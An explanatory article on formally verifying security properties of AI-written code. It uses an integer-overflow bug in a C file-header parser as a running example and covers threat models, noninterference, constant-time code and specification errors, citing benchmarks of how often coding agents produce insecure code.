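# Formal verification of security properties for AI-generated software and artefacts

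## Specifications, proofs and checkers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that an artefact, such as a program or a chip design, meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Researchers have tried to verify operating systems since the 1970s, but the work was so slow and specialised that few programs outside research were ever verified. AI has increased the need for verification and reduced the work involved. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites Google's figure that agents generate 75% of the company's new code, while developers review a shrinking share of what agents write. AI systems have also become competent at writing proofs, which an ordinary program can then check.

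A verified artefact needs the software S, a specification φ (the Greek letter phi), and a proof P that S satisfies φ. Logicians write the claim as

P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

where S ⊨ φ reads "S satisfies φ" and P ⊢ reads "P proves that". An AI system can produce any of the three. The word "secure" appears nowhere in the formula. Security enters only through φ, so a proof against a φ that omits password handling leaves password handling unexamined.

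### A function that reads a file header

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a C function that reads files from strangers. The first eight bytes of each file hold two 32-bit numbers, an offset and a length, and the function must copy that many bytes, starting at that offset, into a buffer. An attacker controls both numbers. The agent writes:

```c
int copy_field(const uint8_t *file, size_t n, uint8_t *out, size_t cap) {
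    if (n < 8) return -1;
    uint32_t off = read_u32(file);
    uint32_t len = read_u32(file + 4);
    if (off + len > n || len > cap) return -1;
    memcpy(out, file + off, len);
    return 0;
}
```

Here n is the size of the file in memory and cap is the size of the buffer. A reasonable φ is that, for every file, n and cap, the function reads only inside the file and writes only inside the buffer. At the copy, this means that off + len ≤ n and len ≤ cap, computed in ordinary whole numbers.

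The code's check does not guarantee this, because a 32-bit sum wraps round to zero at 2³², about 4.3 billion. With off = 2³² − 16 and len = 32, the machine computes a sum of 16, so the check passes for any file of at least 16 bytes and any buffer of at least 32. The copy then starts some four gigabytes past the beginning of the file, and the program either crashes or exposes whatever memory is there. Heartbleed, the flaw in the OpenSSL cryptographic library, also came from trusting a length that an attacker supplied. It survived two years of code review (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*).

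A unit test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Here, tests with a valid file, a truncated file and a file whose length is one too large would all pass despite the bug. Fuzzing runs the function on many generated inputs instead. For a 1,000-byte file and a 1,000-byte buffer, 500,500 of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of numbers trigger the fault, so a fuzzer that drew pairs at random would need about 37 trillion attempts on average. Real fuzzers do better because they try extreme values, such as the largest 32-bit number, and one of them would probably catch this bug within minutes. Khachaturov (2026), in the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, advises against ever deploying an AI-written parser without fuzzing it first. However, even after a week of fuzzing without a crash, any pair that the fuzzer did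 not try could still trigger a fault.

A proof covers all the pairs at once. If the faulty check is replaced with `off > n || len > n - off || len > cap`, any run that reaches the copy has off ≤ n, so n − off cannot drop below zero and the machine's answer agrees with ordinary arithmetic. The run also has len ≤ n − off, so off + len ≤ n, and the last condition gives len ≤ cap. This argument holds for files of every size. It fails for the agent's original check because it would need the machine's sum to equal the true sum, and the pair above shows that the two can differ.

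Something very similar has happened with real code. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rewrite the part of an image library that reads the dimensions of a GIF file. They tried several ways of selecting surrounding code to show the model. With four of them, GPT-5.4 produced code that passed every functional test but failed on an image of zero width. When the selection happened to include a related routine that rejects zero dimensions, the model copied the check and the zero-width attack failed in every run.

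### What the checker settles and what people must read

A proof checker is a deterministic program that accepts a proof only if each step follows the rules of its logic. Its core, the kernel, can be small; de Moura recommends a few thousand lines. Because the kernel checks every step, nobody has to read P, however long or strange it is and whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects a hallucinated proof and the model has to try again. He expects that people will eventually stop looking at the generated code too, but a checked proof justifies this only for the properties that φ covers.

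The checker works on a model, which is a mathematical description of the program, the language or the machine, rather than on the running program. If the model treats C's numbers as ordinary integers that never wrap, the agent's faulty version of the header function satisfies φ, and a checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification services, points out that no checker can determine whether the model represents the implementation or whether the specification expresses what people want. The manual for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, similarly distinguishes whether a theorem's proof is valid from what the theorem's statement means.

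So a person must still read φ and the definitions it uses. They must also read the model, or have good reason to trust the tool that derived it from the code. The guarantee also depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything unproved that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. What this includes depends on the claim. A proof about a program written in Lean requires trust only in Lean's proof-checking kernel, according to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, while a claim about how the compiled program behaves also requires trust in the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the well-known proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel. They include about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware, and the full list is short enough for an engineer to go through item by item.

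### Families of tools

SMT solvers and model checkers need the least help. An SMT solver, such as Z3, decides whether a formula over numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied. For the header function, a tool would use Z3 to search for values that pass the check but break an inequality. Any values it finds can be used as an attack, and if the solver establishes that none exist, the property holds in the model. A model checker explores the states that a model can reach and reports a path to any state that violates the property. In the lecture slides *Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2020), one of the kernel's designers, notes that such methods are automatic but prove only specific properties and suffer from state-space explosion, in which the number of states multiplies with every variable. Some tools therefore search only up to a fixed number of steps, and finding no violation within that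 bound does not prove the property.

In a verification-aware language, such as Dafny or Verus (for Rust), the contract is written alongside the code. A precondition states what the function may assume, here that n and cap are the true sizes, and a postcondition states what it must guarantee. Loops usually need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. The tool turns the code and contract into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, so most of the proof is never written out. De Moura, who created both the SMT solver Z3 and Lean, argues for Lean. He objects that SMT solvers return only pass or fail, which gives an AI system nothing to learn from, and that proofs often break when the solver changes version. The first objection is a little harsh, since Dafny at least identifies the clause it could not prove. Another drawback is that the solver, a large and complicated program,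 usually becomes part of the trusted computing base. The seL4 project rates Z3's assurance below that of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) can state and prove almost anything that mathematics can express, including claims about systems with infinitely many states. The user, human or AI, builds a proof with tactics, which are commands that carry out a proof step or search for one. In Lean and Rocq, the tactics assemble a proof term in a small core language, and the kernel checks the term. This separation is usually called the de Bruijn criterion, as in Rocq's manual. If the kernel is sound, a buggy tactic, or one that a language model picked at random, cannot lead it to accept a false theorem. The drawback was always that a specialist had to steer every proof, which is work that AI now takes over.

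### How often AI-written code is insecure

Published figures for the share of AI output that is secure range from about 10% to 91%, depending on what the researchers asked for and how they judged the result.

The most quoted figure comes from Veracode, which sells static analysis, a way of inspecting code without running it. In its July release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), models passed 56% of security tasks on average, almost the same as a year earlier, and the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the models had to complete 80 functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, each open to one of four weaknesses, and the prompts didn't mention security. Veracode tested the models without the tools and feedback that coding agents have. It used its own static analyser to judge which code passed, and the July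 release ends by recommending its products.

The average also combines very different results for the four weaknesses. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of tasks and SQL injection, where an attacker's text runs as a database command, in 83%. They avoided cross-site scripting, where the text runs in another user's browser, in only 15%, and log injection, which forges log entries, in 12%. A different choice of four weaknesses would have produced a different average. The 56% has no bearing on the header function, because none of the four weaknesses concerns memory safety and none of the tasks is in C.

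Academic groups now mostly test generated code by attacking it as it runs. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests six coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, using hidden functional tests and hidden exploits. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, but even for the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, only 25.1% both worked and withstood the attacks. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on this combined measure from about 25% to 46.2%. Among eight families of weakness, agents did best on memory safety, at 34.3% overall, which the researchers attribute to bounds checks being part of careful coding anyway. The tasks are deliberately hard and come from places where human programmers had already made mistakes, so the rates do not describe code in general. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models,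 and Qwen3.8-Max both helped to write the benchmark and was tested on it, ranking near the middle.

Sun and colleagues tested the case closest to the header function. They removed code at the sites of 20 known memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects and had agents fill each gap twice, once when similar code elsewhere in the project contained the needed safeguard and once when that code lacked it. Without the safeguard, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results fell from 91% to 42%, and the average drop across five agents was 35.4 percentage points. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when later asked to review their vulnerable code.

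In both experiments, a successful exploit proves a flaw, but a failed one does not rule out flaws that nobody tried to exploit. The true rates of secure code on these tasks are therefore, if anything, lower than reported. The bleakest result relies partly on static analysis, which can err in either direction. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of Python snippets, depending on the tool that generated them. The 81 prompts came from a set written to invite weaknesses, the seven tools date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3, and the snippets were assessed by a static analyser and GPT-4o. The largest group of findings were mostly web applications with debug mode switched on.

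None of these experiments gave human programmers the same tasks. Morkonda and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons, which disagree. One found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, while another found no significant difference. The evidence therefore does not establish that AI writes worse code than people do. The problem is urgent because AI produces code with these flaw rates faster than anyone can review it.

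### What a proof used to cost

The seL4 kernel is the usual benchmark for how much effort formal verification used to take. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle script. Kleppmann calculates that this amounts to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries, and the team expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take only six. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, adds that the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines and left out the start-up code.

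Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, many of them simple typos. The expense continued after the first proof, when one new feature that changed less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify.

Kleppmann argues that so few companies followed because, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs that would have removed them. Cheap AI-written proofs change that comparison, and a general-purpose model has already proved that a Lean version of the zlib compression library restores whatever it compresses. Writing the specification is a separate expense. Klein and colleagues wrote the seL4 specification in about four person-months, then made some 300 changes to it as a result of the first stage of the proof.

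## Stating a security property

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, divided proving a system secure into four stages: finding out what its users need, expressing those needs as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. They complained that the "security models" of their day combined the requirement with the description of the system. They separated the two, partly so that researchers could also model an insecure system and explore its flaws.

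A threat model describes the security needs of a piece of code by naming the attacker, what the attacker controls and observes, and the assets at stake. The assets determine what kind of property to write, and the property is then expressed as a formula.

### A threat model for the header function

The attacker writes the file that the header function reads, so they control off, len and the file's size n, but not cap, the size of the output buffer, which the calling program sets. They observe the return value, whether the program crashes and roughly how long it takes. If the program sends the copied field back to whoever uploaded the file, the attacker also observes the buffer's contents.

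One asset is the memory around the output buffer, where an overlong write could replace data that the program relies on. Protecting it means that no write ever lands outside the buffer. Another is the service itself, since a file that made the function run forever would block everyone else. Protecting the service means that the function always finishes. A third is the memory beyond the file, which might hold a password or another customer's document. Keeping that memory secret means that nothing the attacker observes depends on its contents, and this property needs a different kind of formula.

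For the copy itself, the bounds requirement stated earlier becomes this formula:

for every file, n and cap: if the run reaches the copy, then off + len ≤ n and len ≤ cap

This formula represents the attacker only by the words "for every file". A cleverer attacker can only choose a different file, which the formula already covers. Testing by simulated attack does not cover stronger attackers in this way. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, points out that code which withstands today's AI attackers may fall to next year's, or to a private model that the defender never had.

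The formula depends on what the threat model rules out, because it assumes that n is the file's true size throughout the run. If the operating system maps the file directly into memory and the attacker can shorten it during the copy, that assumption fails and the proof no longer applies.

### Memory safety and machine arithmetic

This arithmetic easily goes wrong, as an example with smaller numbers shows. Suppose the offset, the length and their computed sum are all 8-bit numbers, and the file fills a 250-byte buffer. If the attacker writes an offset of 200 and a length of 100, the true sum is 300, but the machine's sum wraps round at 256 to give 44. The naive check off + len ≤ 250 therefore passes, and the read ends at 300, 50 bytes past the end of the buffer.

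An attacker could easily find such a pair. Of the 65,536 possible pairs, 31,626 describe a field that lies inside the buffer. The naive check accepts all of these, but it also accepts 32,630 pairs whose fields run past the end, and it rejects only 1,280. The corrected check, which compares len with 250 − off, rejects the attacker's pair because 100 is more than 50.

The specification can contain the same mistake. If the sum in φ also wraps, φ repeats the naive check, and the faulty code satisfies it. The plus sign in φ must therefore mean addition of ordinary whole numbers. In Lean, for example, adding two UInt32 values wraps, while adding two Nat values does not. A reviewer therefore has to check the types as well as the formula.

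MITRE's *CWE-190*, the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of software flaws, includes a case from OpenSSH 3.3, a program for secure remote login. The program read a count from the network and reserved four bytes of memory for each item. With a count of 1,073,741,824, the product is 2³², which wraps to zero, so the program reserved an empty buffer and then wrote past its end. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2026) lists the same mistake in an October 2026 flaw in llama.cpp, a program that runs language models. The product of the dimensions in a model file wraps to zero, passes the size check and causes out-of-bounds access.

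A bound on one copy is only part of memory safety, which programmers usually describe as a list of forbidden errors, such as reading past a buffer or freeing the same memory twice. In *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017) find such lists unsatisfactory because people disagree about which behaviours count as errors, and because the danger in C comes less from the error than from its consequences, which depend on details such as how the compiler arranged memory. A Java program can also try to read past an array, but the outcome is predictable. The paper instead defines memory safety by what a programmer may conclude from it, namely that a piece of code can neither change nor obtain information about memory that it has no pointer to. For example, an image decoder in a memory-safe language cannot alter an unrelated window on the screen, and a programmer can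 be sure of this without examining the decoder's arithmetic.

### Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

The bounds requirement is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. "The function eventually returns" is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the two terms the definitions that researchers still use. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever, and a property as a set of runs. A program has the property if all its runs are in the set. With α for a finite beginning of a run and β for an infinite continuation, a property P is

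- a safety property if every run outside P has a beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β;
- a liveness property if every α has some β such that αβ is inside P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can repair it. No finite run can violate a liveness property, because the required event might still happen. The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant that every step of the program preserves. The usual way to prove a liveness property is to find a quantity that cannot decrease forever, such as the number of bytes left to copy, and show that it keeps decreasing.

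Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the function returns the right answer" combines "it never returns a wrong answer" with "it returns". For a service under attack, liveness is a weak guarantee, since a function that returns after a century satisfies it. A limit of a million steps is more useful, and it is a safety property because a run violates it at an identifiable point, the step after the millionth.

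Neither kind of property can express secrecy. If a program prints 7, one cannot tell from that run alone whether the 7 came from a secret. One has to compare it with another run in which the secret is different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) therefore models a system as the set T of all its runs and defines a hyperproperty H as a set of permitted systems, so that T satisfies H if T ∈ H. Secrecy is a hyperproperty, and so is "the mean response time over all runs is below one second", because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

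### Noninterference and running two copies

The standard hyperproperty for secrecy is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer defined it for groups of users who share a machine. One group does not interfere with another if deleting all its commands would make no difference to what the other group sees:

for every sequence of commands w and every user u in the second group: view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w))

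Here purge(w) is w without the first group's commands. The formula compares two runs, one with those commands and one without. For a program with a public input p, a secret input s and a public output, the corresponding formula is:

for all p, s₁ and s₂: out(p, s₁) = out(p, s₂)

In the header function, p is the file and s is the memory beyond it. With the 8-bit numbers above, two runs on the same file with different bytes at positions 250 to 299 fill the output buffer differently, so the faulty version violates noninterference. The corrected version satisfies it because it reads only the file and so cannot copy anything else. Most programs that handle secrets have to read them, though, so a bounds property cannot replace noninterference for those programs.

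SMT solvers and model checkers normally examine one run at a time. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, get round this by joining two copies of the program into one, with separate variables:

```c
assume(pub1 == pub2);
out1 = f(pub1, sec1);
out2 = f(pub2, sec2);
assert(out1 == out2);
```

The tool treats sec1 and sec2 as unconstrained. If it finds values that make the assertion fail, those values are two secrets that an attacker can tell apart. The assertion concerns a single run of the combined program, so it is an ordinary safety property. Checking the combined program is also more precise than using a type system that tracks secrets through the code. Such a type system rejects a program that sets its output to the secret and then overwrites that output with 0, even though both outputs of the combined program are 0 and the assertion holds.

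Clarkson and Schneider generalised the method. If at most k runs are enough to expose any violation of a hyperproperty, the hyperproperty is equivalent to a safety property of k copies of the system run side by side. For example, suppose a system splits a key into five shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and each run may reveal one share. Checking that the runs never reveal all five shares between them requires five copies. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* later proposed logics whose formulas refer to several runs at once. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* uses self-composition to check hyperproperties with tools that engineers already apply to the designs of industrial systems.

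Many versions of noninterference still permit some leaks. Clarkson and Schneider describe one that treats two outputs as equal if one is the beginning of the other, which allows a program to leak information by stopping or hanging. For example, a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hangs when it reaches the secret number, meets this definition but reveals the whole secret. A leak of one bit per run can be just as serious if the attacker can repeat the run, as *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows for a retry loop in an AI agent. Strict noninterference, by contrast, forbids releases that some programs need to make. A login check has to reveal whether a guess was right, which depends on the stored password, so its specification must state exactly what the program may release.

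### Functional specifications and secrets

A functional specification describes what results a program may return. It can be true of every run and still give a secret no protection. Take the specification "output any bit", which means that out = 0 or out = 1, and this implementation:

```c
int any_bit(int secret_bit) {
    return secret_bit;
}
```

The function satisfies its specification because every run returns 0 or 1, but it violates noninterference because two runs with different secret bits return different results.

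Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, in which a system chooses at random whether to output 0, 1 or the secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret". Programmers normally consider it safe to implement a loose design by removing some of its choices, because every remaining behaviour was already allowed. But removing the first two choices here leaves a program that always outputs the secret, which violates the policy.

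If a specification permits two different outputs for the same public input, an implementation can use the choice to signal a secret bit. "Return a session number that is not in use" leaves such a choice, and so do unspecified padding bytes or an unspecified order of search results. If the specification determines every public output from the public inputs alone, the implementation has no such choice in its outputs, although it may still have one in its running time. Where some freedom has to remain, φ should also require that equal public inputs give equal public outputs. Clarkson and Schneider proved that such properties, unlike the policy in their example, still hold when choices are removed. The requirement would also reject a program that picks session numbers at random, unless the specification treats the random numbers as an extra input that is the same in both runs.

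### Access control, constant-time code and cryptographic games

Access control requires every operation to be within the rights of whoever requested it. Clarkson and Schneider express it as a safety property:

for every step i: rights needed at step i ⊆ matrix at step i − 1 [subject, object]

The matrix records what each subject, such as a user, may do to each object, such as a file. Using the matrix from the previous step prevents an operation from granting itself the rights it needs. The formula does not cover what happens after a permitted read, so a program that may read a file can go on to publish it. It also assumes that the matrix is correct and that the subject is who they claim to be. Goguen and Meseguer's approach leaves out authentication too. Suppose a system refuses access by answering "permission denied" if a file exists and "not found" if it does not. This satisfies the access-control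 formula but reveals which files exist. Noninterference would require the same answer in both cases.

Constant-time execution protects secrets from an attacker who measures how a program runs. Despite the name, the usual definition does not mention time. It is noninterference with a different output:

for all p, s₁ and s₂: leak(p, s₁) = leak(p, s₂)

Here leak is the sequence of branches the program takes and memory addresses it uses. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a C function, much like the header function, that copies part of an array from a secret starting position. The obvious version tests whether each position is in range, so its branches reveal where the copying starts. A second version replaces the test with arithmetic, but it keeps writing to the first output address until it reaches the secret position, so its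 addresses reveal the start. It also computes a remainder by division, and on some processors the time this takes depends on the numbers involved. The safe version visits every output position for every input position, which is much slower.

The definition can be too strict for working code. Almeida and colleagues give the example of a decryption routine in the NaCl library that stops early when a message fails its authenticity check. This branch depends on the secret key, but the return value reveals the failure anyway, so their definition lets a user mark the result of the check as public.

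It can also be too weak, because it assumes that a processor executes only the instructions the program calls for. Modern processors guess which way a branch will go and start executing before they know. In an example from Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, a program stores a secret in an array, overwrites the array with public values in a loop, then reads an entry and uses it as an address. The program is constant-time. In a Spectre attack, however, the attacker trains the processor to guess that the loop has already finished. The processor then reads the secret and uses it as an address, which leaves a trace that remains after the processor discovers its mistake and discards the results. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues handle this by adding the attacker's choice of guesses, d, as an input:

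for all p, s₁, s₂ and d: leak(p, s₁, d) = leak(p, s₂, d)

They proved that a program meets this stronger requirement exactly when a transformed version, which takes d as an ordinary input, is constant-time in the old sense. Existing tools can therefore check the stronger requirement. Their main result covers one variant of Spectre, and an extension covers another. Neither definition covers power consumption or any other measurement outside leak.

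Encryption cannot satisfy noninterference at all, because the encrypted message depends on the secret one. Cryptographers instead require that nobody with realistic computing power can exploit the dependence, and they state this as a game. A referee picks a random key and a random bit b. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and the referee encrypts m₀ if b is 0 and m₁ if b is 1. After seeing the result, and the encryptions of any other messages they ask for, the attacker guesses b. Random guessing succeeds half the time, so the scheme is secure if

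|Pr[guess = b] − ½| ≤ ε for every attacker who takes at most t steps

where ε is tiny and t is enormous. The limit on t is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. A proof usually shows that anyone who wins the game could also solve some problem that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, to be hard. The game leaves out the length of the message, which is why m₀ and m₁ must be equally long, and everything else that the referee does not hand over. Timing is the best-known omission. Almeida and colleagues cite attacks, including one called Lucky 13, that used it to recover data from connections protected by SSL/TLS, the encryption behind secure websites.

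### Whether "secure" differs from "correct"

Some verification researchers see no real distinction between secure and correct software. They argue that software must be correct to be secure, because attackers build exploits by combining small unintended behaviours that each look harmless. Conversely, hardly anyone would call a program with a glaring security hole correct. MITRE lists a case that supports their view, an integer overflow in a securely coded mail program. People considered it unrealistic to exploit in 2005, but changes in technology had made exploitation easier by 2020.

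The traditional reply is that security requirements behave differently from functional ones. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that stepwise development tends not to preserve them and that forbidding certain behaviours is not enough to capture them. The any_bit function meets its specification but is insecure. Defenders of the first view can answer that the specification was incomplete, and that any_bit is incorrect once φ includes noninterference.

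That answer is right by definition, but the distinction still matters when deciding how much to specify. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-generated code, observes that a complete specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Goguen and Meseguer, by contrast, expected security policies to be very simple in general. The bounds requirement for the header function fits on one line, and a function that rejects every file satisfies it. That function would be useless, but it would leak nothing from memory. So it is reasonable to prove a few short security properties first, as long as nobody concludes that the remaining bugs are harmless.

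### Whether properties can be reused

It would be convenient to write a short security property once and apply it to every program. Sceptics object that a property refers to the observable behaviour of a particular program, so nobody can write it before knowing that behaviour. They grant that some hyperproperties make sense across many programs, but find even these hard to formalise usefully.

Constant-time execution is the best counterexample. Almeida and colleagues used a tool called ct-verif to check the same property on code from NaCl, OpenSSL, FourQlib and other cryptographic libraries. The user only had to mark which inputs and outputs were public. Like self-composition, ct-verif pairs two runs of the program, but it can assume that both follow the same path, because taking different paths would already violate the property. This keeps the combined program small enough to check automatically.

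A language can go further and guarantee a property for every program written in it. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that every program in their small language is noninterfering with memory it cannot reach. The theorem assumes that memory never runs out and that programs cannot inspect the internal labels of memory blocks. Real languages relax such conditions for speed or convenience. Some of the relaxations the researchers examined lose some secrecy but still protect unreachable memory from changes, while others remove the guarantee entirely. Garby and colleagues proved a similar noninterference theorem for every program in a language for AI agents.

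The sceptics are right that a library can supply the formula, but each program needs its own definitions, and reviewers have to read these as carefully as the formula. For the access-control formula, someone has to define the subjects, the objects and the rights that each operation needs, which differ between a hospital and a bank. The labels for constant-time checking are short but just as important, because if someone marks a secret key as public, the tool will accept code that leaks it. Business rules, such as who may approve a refund, generally have to be written from scratch.

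### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem therefore seems to rule out formal verification of security properties.

The reason is easiest to see for memory safety. For any program M, one can build a new program that first runs M in isolation, so that M cannot cause a memory error, and then reads past the end of a buffer. The new program is memory-safe exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could decide memory safety for every program could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

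The theorem rules out an algorithm that always answers and is right about every program, but not a proof about one particular program, such as the short proof of the header function's bounds. Even for harder programs, checking a finished proof always ends, and a search that tries all possible proofs in order will eventually find one if it exists. However, the search cannot always recognise that no proof exists, so an AI system that has failed to find one after a week has not shown that the program is unsafe.

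Every automatic tool therefore involves some compromise. A type system always gives an answer but rejects some secure programs, such as the one that overwrites the secret with 0. Self-composition in principle rejects no secure programs, but the problem the solver must then decide is often undecidable. For safety properties, the method of invariants is relatively complete, meaning that if the property holds, an invariant argument for it exists, given the necessary facts about numbers and data. Clarkson and Schneider extended this result to hyperproperties that k runs can refute.

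Rice's theorem applies to an algorithm that must handle any program it receives. A developer or coding agent can also replace code that is hard to verify with an equivalent that is easier to reason about, as with the rewritten check in the header function.

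## Writing the specification and testing it

Suppose an AI system has to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean but writes "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both statements are true, so Lean accepts a correct proof of either, and nothing in the result reveals the mistake. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) uses this example to argue that a proof assistant does not protect against mistranslation. In software, the equivalent mistake is a specification φ that differs from what people wanted. Engineers call the search for such mistakes validation, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) observes that formal methods specialists tend to neglect it in favour of verification.

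### Where specifications come from

People who write φ by hand have to settle questions that an informal request leaves open. *AI is making software harder to secure*, an article by Runtime Verification, which sells such work, argues that the writer has to name everyone the system trusts and every property it must preserve. For example, nobody can write the header function's precondition without deciding who guarantees that n is the file's true size. But writing specifications by hand takes time, and people make mistakes too, as the 300 or so changes to the seL4 specification showed.

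An existing standard or program saves much of this work because people have already made the decisions and tried them out. If an agent rewrites an old library, φ can require the new version to return the same results as the old one. A project's fuzz tests can also supply specifications, since many state a condition that should hold for every input. For written requirements, *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model splits a document into individual requirements, discards those that cannot be checked against the system's model, and translates the rest into queries for a model checker.

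Any errors in such a source end up in φ. If the old library has an overflow, a φ that requires the same results also requires the overflow. Even textbooks contain errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 mathematical statements from four textbooks as translation exercises, and 18 were false as printed or had lost necessary context during extraction.

AI drafts take little effort to produce, so a developer can ask for several and compare them. Drafts are safest for loop invariants and the contracts of internal functions. If one of these is wrong, either the function's own proof or a proof about the code that calls it normally fails, so the mistake wastes effort but does not create false confidence. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that drafts such contracts for C programs. When a proof fails, the system can revise its earlier contracts, and a separate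 critic looks for contracts that are true but too weak to be useful. On 50 programs from 14 real projects, it reached 96.8% precision and 89.0% recall, meaning roughly that few stated properties were wrong and few necessary ones were missing. The top-level φ is riskier to draft this way because no further proof depends on it, so a mistake can go unnoticed.

Questioning the user, which researchers call elicitation, can bring out information missing from the original request. In nl2spec, a tool in the survey *Working Document -- Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (2025), a model drafts a formal specification and the user refines it step by step. Tools for the specification language Alloy draw examples that satisfy or violate a draft, so that subject experts can spot errors without reading formulas. SpecFirst, a more recent proposal, elicits the expected behaviour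 before an agent starts programming.

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether asking the developer questions leads to more correct specifications, using 189 tasks that each require a specification in Lean. One model asked up to three questions in one setting and up to ten in another. A second model, playing the developer, could see the correct specification but could answer only what was asked, in at most three sentences of plain language. The first model then wrote a clearer description for a third to translate into Lean. With GPT-5.6 as the translator, the share of correct specifications rose from 59.3% to 65.6% under either limit. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played all three roles, the share fell from 60.3% to 57.7% with up to three questions and to 56.1% with up to ten.

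None of these changes is statistically conclusive. The losses were mostly in postconditions, which suggests that the richer descriptions were harder to translate. The simulated developer had access to the right answer, which real users would not have, so the study does not show how well elicitation works with people. For a security property, the most useful questions would probably be about the threat model.

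### How specifications go wrong

Preconditions and postconditions can each be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all four faults with a function that must return the first position of a number in a sorted array, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Fault | Faulty specification | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Every element must be larger than the one before | It excludes the valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
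| Precondition too loose | The array need not be sorted | It admits the array 3, 2, 3 |
| Postcondition too strict | The result must be a position | It rejects −1 when the number is absent |
| Postcondition too loose | The result may be any position of the number | It accepts position 3 for the number 20 in the first array, although 20 first occurs at position 1 |

A postcondition that is too loose allows a faulty program to pass verification. A precondition that is too strict does the same, because the proof does not cover the inputs it excludes, and an attacker can send those inputs. A strict postcondition or a loose precondition mainly causes correct programs to fail. In one task, the program had to find a point shared by all but one of a set of rectangles, and the input was guaranteed to have such a point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro left this guarantee out of the precondition.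 No program can meet the resulting specification, because some sets of rectangles have no such point.

A precondition can be so strict that no input satisfies it. The specification then holds vacuously, whatever the program does. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) found an example in the output of Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. They took a correct reasoning step about a number x for which 3ˣ = 5 and made it false by changing a 45 to a 51. For the correct step, Kimina declared x to be a real number, and x ≈ 1.465 solves the equation. For the false step, it silently declared x to be a natural number. No natural number solves the equation, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

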